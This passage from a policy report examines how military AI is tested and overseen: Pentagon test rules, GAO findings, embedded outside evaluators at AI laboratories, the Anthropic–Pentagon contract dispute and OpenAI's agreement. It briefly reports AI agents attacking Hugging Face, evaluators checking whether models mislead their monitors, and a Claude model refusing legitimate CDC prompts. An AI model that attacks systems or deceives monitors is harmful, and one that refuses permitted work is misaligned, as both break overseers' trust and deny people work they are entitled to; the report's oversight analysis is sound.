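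The pathway handled frequent software releases and general cybersecurity well, and Lugo and Davis judge it a workable basis for testing AI. Its coverage was weak or missing for training data governance, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain and responding when performance drifts. Controls for human oversight are in supplementary documents, not in the core documents that programme offices work from, and each office has to interpret them itself.

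For the vehicle-marking software, an office could complete its acquisition, test and cybersecurity strategies without writing down how long an operator should look at a box or what change in error rates should prompt a new trial. An experienced manager would probably add both. Lugo and Davis recommend a special AI branch of the pathway that builds these requirements into the documents managers already have to write.

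A scenario study can show what the guidance contains, but not how offices behave. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, provides some evidence of that. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Ten selected cases cannot establish how common these problems are across all 378 uses, but they do show that a programme's requirements can omit the principles entirely. The projects surveyed included target recognition, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't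 always followed, report shows* (2026).

Staffing is part of the explanation. By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO recommended that the Pentagon address those workforce needs and define roles in the forum where its components discuss such problems.

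### Britain and Australia name an officer

The British directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. JSP 936 would therefore apply to both the vehicle-marking software and the language model bought to summarise supply reports, without anyone first having to decide whether either was a weapon. It also requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Australia's 2025 policy settings likewise require a named accountable officer.

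A duty to name someone is easy to test, because an inspector can ask for the name. It also addresses a weakness of the American senior review, which involves three senior officials only briefly, at two points in a weapon's life, and leaves the many systems outside its scope to others. When the supplier retrains the vehicle-marking model, the named officer is the obvious person to decide whether the army may keep using it.

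Requiring a named officer to sign for a system does not show that the officer knows anything about it. An officer could sign for forty systems without ever seeing an error rate and still meet the requirement. To be useful, the rule would have to specify what evidence the officer must see and give the officer power to suspend a system over a commander's objection.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem: existing technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified person and checking its legal authority as it runs. That might suit agents that plan operations or pass requests between headquarters. For the vehicle-marking software, a dated signature next to the version number would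 serve most of the same purpose at a fraction of the cost.

Both countries' rules remain policy, and the ministry that appoints the officer can also reduce the officer's powers. Neither appointment by itself gives outsiders access to the evidence.

### What changes when Congress legislates

The department can change a directive whenever it chooses, but only Congress can amend or repeal a statute, and officials may waive it only where its text allows. Breaking a statute is unlawful, although few outsiders could get an American court to hear a case about a weapons test. In practice Congress enforces such laws itself, through budgets, hearings and its power to withhold consent to appointments.

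Federal law establishes the post of director of the test office and bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. Hegseth therefore could not abolish the office, but he could shrink it, because the law left him free to decide how many people would do the required work. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the order was to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions", so in effect only the functions required by statute had to be kept.

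The office's formal mandate also leaves out the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route through which the Pentagon buys many new weapons. The services might want to buy AI weapons this way. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require, Defense News reported. GAO has asked Congress to consider explicitly including these programmes in the law.

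Congress has so far regulated autonomous weapons mainly by requiring the Pentagon to report on them. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and to explain it. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These duties are binding, and Congress can easily check whether the Pentagon has met them. They also give legislators a way to learn about individual weapons that the Pentagon refuses to discuss in public. But they leave the content of the directive to the Pentagon, which could delete the phrase on human judgement and still comply with the fiscal 2024 act by notifying the committees and explaining the change.

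Even a demand for information can fail if Congress leaves it out of the text of the law. The explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations act, which guides departments but is not part of that text, directed the test office to report within 60 days on the effects of its reorganisation. The office had not done so by May 2026.

Proposals to go further are before Congress. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (2026), a bill on secure and accountable use of AI by the Pentagon, which went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to implement outstanding AI recommendations. Congress usually passes such measures in the annual defence authorization act, and the fiscal 2027 act is the first in which it could respond to the June memorandum and GAO's findings. A short, useful provision could keep the test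 duties of Directive 3000.09 in force even if the Pentagon changes or cancels the directive, extend them to software that proposes targets, and require the Pentagon to report each waiver with its reasons.

The Pentagon's plans for a new command suggest why the exact wording would matter. Hegseth wants a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, but Congress must authorise its creation by statute. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the officials in charge as writing that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

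## What can a supplier's internal review show?

The company that builds an AI system usually tests it before any army does. Now that the Pentagon has fewer independent testers, its commanders probably depend more on what the supplier found. A supplier uses its internal review to decide what it will build, how well a product must work before release and who may buy it. The supplier writes the criteria and can change them.

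### How companies review their own products

A company's *usage policy* lists what customers may not do with its product. A safety or ethics board settles hard cases, engineers test the product before release, and management can refuse to sell it. Refusal is the strongest of these tools, but the company loses it once it delivers the product. After that, the company depends on its contract, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude.

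OpenAI reported on its testing through the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, under which companies describe their own practices. OpenAI combines its own results with those of outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *Red teams*, testers who try to make a system misbehave, may repeat their tests periodically or when the infrastructure, the code or the threats change. OpenAI reports some of the findings in a system card, a document published with a model. It has also defended outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation", which is a real risk for any company that tests its own systems.

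A system card describes a model in general, but an officer who wants the model to rank trucks needs a test with trucks, which the laboratory has no particular reason to run.

Defence firms know from the start that their product is for military use, but their reviews have other weaknesses. Anke Allenhöfer, the defence company lawyer who wrote for the Lieber Institute, says that lawyers, compliance officers, engineers and ethics staff often work separately. Allenhöfer wants them to meet at fixed checkpoints, such as the architecture review, and judge the design against written legal criteria. Disagreements would go to more senior managers before development continues. At such a meeting, a lawyer for the vehicle-marking supplier could ask for a log of how long each operator looks at each box, while it is still easy to add one. Allenhöfer also warns that careful firms may lose out if armies reward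 only price, delivery dates and technical performance.

### Google's withdrawn pledge

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google did not renew the contract and adopted a set of AI principles. These listed four "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still there on 30 January 2025.

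Google removed it on 4 February. In the replacement text, quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018.

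Google's old pledge was fairly testable. People could argue about whether targeting software counts as a weapon, but anyone who found Google building a missile seeker would have known it had broken the pledge. The new text depends on "appropriate", a vague word that the American and British governments also use. Google did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

The episode also shows how little one refusal can achieve. After Google left Maven, other suppliers continued the work, and American forces still had the platform for the war in Iran. Refusing a sale keeps a company's product out of a system but provides no evidence about whether the replacement works better or worse.

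### What the supplier knows, and what it can't see

The supplier of the vehicle-marking software knows which footage the model was trained on, which vehicles it confuses and how each version compares with the last. If the training footage contained no snow, the supplier can find that out in an afternoon, while the army might not find out until it uses the software in winter.

With a general-purpose model, the supplier's advantage is larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what it will show Apollo Research. The list includes unreleased models, checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors. Such evidence exists only inside a laboratory, and a customer who can only send questions to the finished model would struggle to reconstruct it.

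The supplier can see much less after delivery. On a classified network, it may never see the officers' questions, the model's answers or the reports of mistakes. Another contractor may have connected the model to maps, sensors and messaging tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has pointed out that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. Good surrounding software can even let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

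The supplier also can't see how carefully operators check the system's marks. On the road where the vehicle-marking system wrongly marks 45 civilian vehicles, careful operators might reject 40 of them, leaving five on the commander's list. Hurried operators might reject only five, leaving 40. The supplier's test results are the same in both cases.

A supplier can therefore give good evidence that version 2 marks 8 percent of the civilian vehicles in a given set of footage, but very little evidence that humans control the strikes, a claim it may be tempted to advertise.

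### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some severe risks arise while a company is still using the model internally, and many depend on the procedures around the model. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

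In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

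The terms vary considerably. The table draws on the EconoTimes article, Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
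| **What the company can keep out of the report** | Information in predefined sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Apollo and Transluce are allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

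METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders would be even less likely to see evidence that was also classified.

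METR's access was still useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. In its confidential report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible but gave the wrong impression, much like the vehicle-marking supplier's 99 percent, and noticing this required access to the private figures.

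OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

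Under one of Transluce's terms, the complete, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A similar term would suit military AI well. An army could let evaluators with security clearance send their full findings to a body outside the chain of command.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some.

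Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that each of the six companies must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that the companies will publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

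Anyone can check whether a company has kept its commitment to hire an auditor, but Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards and will have to use their own criteria or the company's until the standards are set. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation.

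### Do these checks reach military use?

Neither the evaluators' work nor the accord appears to cover military deployments. OpenAI describes its first assessments as covering models "during training and internal use", meaning use by OpenAI itself. At Anthropic, METR's access resembles that of the company's own risk teams, so if those teams can't see what happens on a classified network, METR presumably can't either. Published accounts of the accord describe duties inside the companies, and none mentions duties that continue once an armed force is using a model. Specialist defence suppliers, such as the maker of the vehicle-marking software, are not parties to the accord.

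The checks could still help a military customer indirectly. An army that uses a laboratory's model to summarise intelligence would want to know if METR found that the model misleads its monitors. The army would then have to work out for itself whether the finding applies to the version it uses, with its own tools and staff.

### Who disciplines the reviewer?

An internal reviewer who blocks a military sale costs the employer money, and outside evaluators can have a similar conflict of interest when the company they evaluate pays them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no settled system exists for funding such work. Transluce avoids the problem by taking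 no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

Money is only part of the objection. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Similarly, an aviation regulator that lets a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft can withdraw that power.

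Gyges is right about authority. The evidence on independence is more mixed, because METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic and told readers how much evidence was missing. But that is only one report, and it concerned research speed and did not put a sale at risk.

The usual reply is that firms have other reasons to behave well, such as the risk of a staff revolt, damage to their reputation or objections from their insurers. The best evidence for this comes from Google, where a staff protest helped to end a military contract and produced a written pledge. Staff pressure can therefore work, but the pledge lasted less than seven years, so an army can't count on such pressure for the life of a weapon.

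Reputational pressure also depends on people knowing what happened. After the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public, two laboratories promised to let evaluators in. Critics could then compare OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise because both were public. If a model on a classified network helps select the wrong truck as a target, the people who know may be forbidden to tell anyone, which would leave the supplier's reputation unharmed.

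The case for insurers is the weakest, since there is little public evidence that any insurer has made a supplier change a military AI system. Liability policies commonly exclude losses from war, and an insurer that will never pay for a mistaken strike has little reason to demand both error rates before covering the vehicle-marking software, even though it could.

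## What can a contract enforce against a military customer?

A supplier's usage policy binds an army only if the army agrees to it in a contract. A contract can also set how well the software must perform, who receives the test data and what happens if the product fails. Its terms are binding because neither party can waive the other's rights, but the two can agree to waive a term without telling anyone.

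### Six kinds of term

A contract for the vehicle-marking software might include these terms:

| Term | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance requirement** | A maximum share of civilian vehicles that the software may mark | The army, by rejecting the product or withholding payment |
| **Test data rights** | The supplier hands over its trial footage and both error rates for every version | The army |
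| **Audit rights** | The army inspects training records, or the supplier inspects operator logs | Whichever party holds the right |
| **Use limit** | No strike unless an operator has approved that vehicle | The supplier, if it learns of a breach |
| **Technical limit** | The software runs only on servers at headquarters, never on a drone | The supplier, through the way it builds and delivers the product |
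| **Termination** | Either party may leave on stated grounds | Whichever party holds the right |

Most of these contract terms are easier for the army to enforce than for the supplier. The army can measure an error rate itself and refuse to pay if it is too high. A use limit is harder for the supplier to enforce because the evidence of a breach is on the army's network. Audit rights could solve this, but few armies would let a software company read their strike logs.

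American procurement law makes it harder for a supplier to enforce limits on how the military uses its product. The government can end most contracts for its own convenience, while the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working until a dispute is resolved. A supplier that proves a breach can normally recover money, but judges rarely order the government to stop using a product. Some AI agreements fall outside these standard rules, so their own wording matters more. A technical limit, such as making the software unable to run on a drone, avoids the problem because it does not need a court to enforce it.

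The family in a wrongly marked truck can enforce none of the six. A contract generally gives rights only to its parties and to people whom the parties meant to benefit, and armies don't buy targeting software for the benefit of people near the target. The family probably couldn't obtain the contract either. Voters are in much the same position, although their representatives can ask to see it. (Whether victims can sue the supplier for negligence is a question of liability law.)

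### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best public evidence of what happens when a supplier insists on use limits. Most of the facts below come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

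As Lin explained in the order, Anthropic could not enforce these limits technologically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

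In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Such an *any-lawful-use clause* lets the customer use a product for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

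Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

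Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording.

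Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one before Lin in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

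On 26 March Lin issued an interim order blocking the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older statute. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed on 2 April, and both sides then asked the appeals court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

In her main ruling, on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

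The D.C. Circuit considered a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

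Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court's majority read the act to cover the risk that any person, even with good motives, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that manipulation under the act had to be deceptive and subversive, which would exclude a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

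The rulings are partly compatible, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

Neither dispute is clearly over. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*,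 Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's August ruling, but no appeal appears to have become public by early December. Lin's ruling against one designation still stands, while the other designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

The cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, besides choosing another supplier. Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers as undisputed. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether a supplier could enforce a use limit that the Pentagon had broken, and neither required the Pentagon to accept such limits. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that refuses the government's terms can lose both its own contract and its place in systems that other contractors build for the Pentagon, which makes insisting on a use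 limit much more expensive.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that at a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If that is right, the problem extends well beyond Anthropic, because the Pentagon will also struggle to establish that an honest supplier's model is reliable. Lin noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before deployment, and that the government had not explained in the record why those tests were insufficient.

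### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The next day, it published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. After critics called the terms vague, OpenAI negotiated additions, which it published on 2 March. In The Intercept's (2026) view, the company's explanations that week only raised more questions.

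The table compares Anthropic's terms, as the court record describes them, with the wording OpenAI published.

| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | Most uses, apart from the two prohibitions | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
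| **Surveillance, original wording** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the listed laws |
| **Surveillance, 2 March addition** | None | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially |
| **Other decisions** | No comparable limit among the two it kept | No high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a human |
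| **Technical control** | None over a deployed model | Cloud deployment only, with safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates |

OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's prohibition. It applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack. An autonomous drone that passed the directive's senior review might therefore comply with the clause. OpenAI says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if those later change. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The president has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, so the missing date may soon matter.

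The March addition improved the surveillance terms, since the government can sometimes buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. OpenAI also says the Pentagon assured it that intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use its services without a new agreement, but the clauses it published do not include that promise. The addition did not change the weapons clause.

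OpenAI has the stronger position on verification. It runs the safety filters itself and has engineers with security clearance working with the Pentagon, and it says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had nothing similar. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than those the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, or even toothless. The published text supports this for the wording on weapons, but not for the technical controls.

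Those controls also have limits. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running the model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for a drone whose link an enemy may jam, but a drone with a working link could still receive targets from a model in the cloud. And if an officer asks the model to rank ten trucks, a filter may classify the request as lawful without any way to detect whether someone will check the answer before a strike.

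OpenAI says that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke its terms, "as with any contract". How quickly it could do so depends on clauses OpenAI has not published. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also apply to OpenAI, since a company that can update filters on a live service has more power to interrupt that service than Anthropic had over Claude. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

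### The June memorandum

In NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, the White House tries to remove suppliers' power to interrupt a system and calls for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". According to Carahsoft, which sells software to government, the main requirement is that agencies ensure, by contract or other means, that no supplier or adversary can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval.

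Much of this is good assurance practice, since the army's test results would be out of date if a supplier installed a retrained model overnight. But the same requirement stops a supplier from switching off a product that an army is misusing. It would presumably also require OpenAI to get approval before updating filters on a fielded system, which might weaken its best safeguard.

A written use limit is different because it doesn't disable or modify anything. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) highlights the greater risk to a supplier that insists on one, which is the memorandum's order to drop companies with a "pattern of conduct" against policy. Hegseth's January order made it Pentagon policy to allow any lawful use, so an agency could treat repeated demands for narrower terms as such a pattern. The firm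 also expects agencies to turn the memorandum's framework into contract requirements.

### Who should set the limits?

The government has a strong case for deciding how its forces use what they buy. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and commanders need to know that a system will work when they need it. Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies.

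In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical product. The D.C. Circuit majority shared the concern, describing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court record gives little support for that fear about a deployed Claude model, because Anthropic could not shut it down. A model trained to refuse certain requests is a more realistic worry. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

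Suppliers have a narrower case, which is that an AI company may decline to vouch for a use that its tests do not support, just as a manufacturer can rate a crane for ten tonnes without making construction policy. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

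This defence fits the limit on autonomous warfare well, because Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. It fits the surveillance limit less well. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Congress is the right body to correct that, and a company that fills the gap by contract is making policy, even if the policy is sensible.

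A contract could include a reliability limit that expires when the evidence changes. For example, it could bar a model from selecting targets on its own until it had met an agreed error rate in trials both sides accepted. Once the model passed, the government would still decide whether to use the weapon, and the supplier would not have to endorse a use it believed unsafe. None of the wording made public in this dispute takes that approach.

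### Requirements set by the buyer

A government can set its own limits in the requirements it writes before inviting bids, without waiting for a supplier to propose them. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) studied this approach for SIPRI in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, using public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They conclude that procurement can put a state's legal duties and its promises on responsible AI into practice, but only if the state designs it for that purpose.

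They emphasize two stages. When an army specifies what it wants, it should turn broad principles into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements". When it signs the contract, it should settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. Adding such terms later is harder because the supplier may already have built a product that cannot meet them.

Suppose the army wants 95 of every 100 marks made by the vehicle-marking software to be right on a road with 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones. If the software marks 95 of the military vehicles, it may mark at most 5 of the civilian ones. The contract should therefore cap wrong marks at 5 in 900, or about 0.6 percent of civilian vehicles, which is one-ninth of the 5 percent rate that looked good in the supplier's trial. If the contract said only "95 percent accurate", the army could end up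 paying for software that marks too many civilian vehicles.

Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. They argue that this would spare suppliers expensive redesigns and shorten negotiations. It would also give outsiders a standard for judging the army. Finally, they recommend that states discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, since each is now working out the same problems alone.

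Researchers have found it difficult to establish how far states already apply their commitments when they buy AI, so the case for using procurement to enforce them rests more on its potential than on a record of success. One obstacle is speed, because traditional procurement suits long projects like the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force first conceived in the mid-1990s and began receiving in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told British legislators that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service with continuous updates, so the contract has to require that every update undergo the same tests as the system did at delivery.

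Lack of expertise is another obstacle. Goussac and Boulanin say that armies must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, which requires technical staff that many of them lack. Even good trials reveal only some of the ways a machine-learning system might fail.

The study deliberately leaves out AI for support work such as logistics. A language model bought to summarise supply reports would therefore fall outside its proposals, even if an officer later used the model to rank trucks. A contract could address this by naming the approved purpose, requiring new tests before any change, and obliging the army to notify its own weapons reviewer.

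The army can relax requirements that it wrote itself. If it needs the vehicle-marking software by spring and the best product marks 20 civilian vehicles in 900, it can accept the product and amend the contract. That may be the right decision in an emergency, but outsiders could judge it only if the army had to publish the change and its reasons.

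## What international rules have been agreed or proposed, and can they be tested?

No treaty yet deals specifically with military AI. States have written voluntary texts about it, and since 2024 they have been drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. An army and its supplier can quietly agree to drop a contract term, but a treaty is harder to relax because the other parties would have to agree.

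### Two voluntary texts

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a final version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China, Russia and India have not. The declaration covers every military use of AI, from software that marks vehicles to language models that summarise supply reports. Under it, states should review the legality of their systems, give each one a well-defined use, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, test them throughout their service and keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

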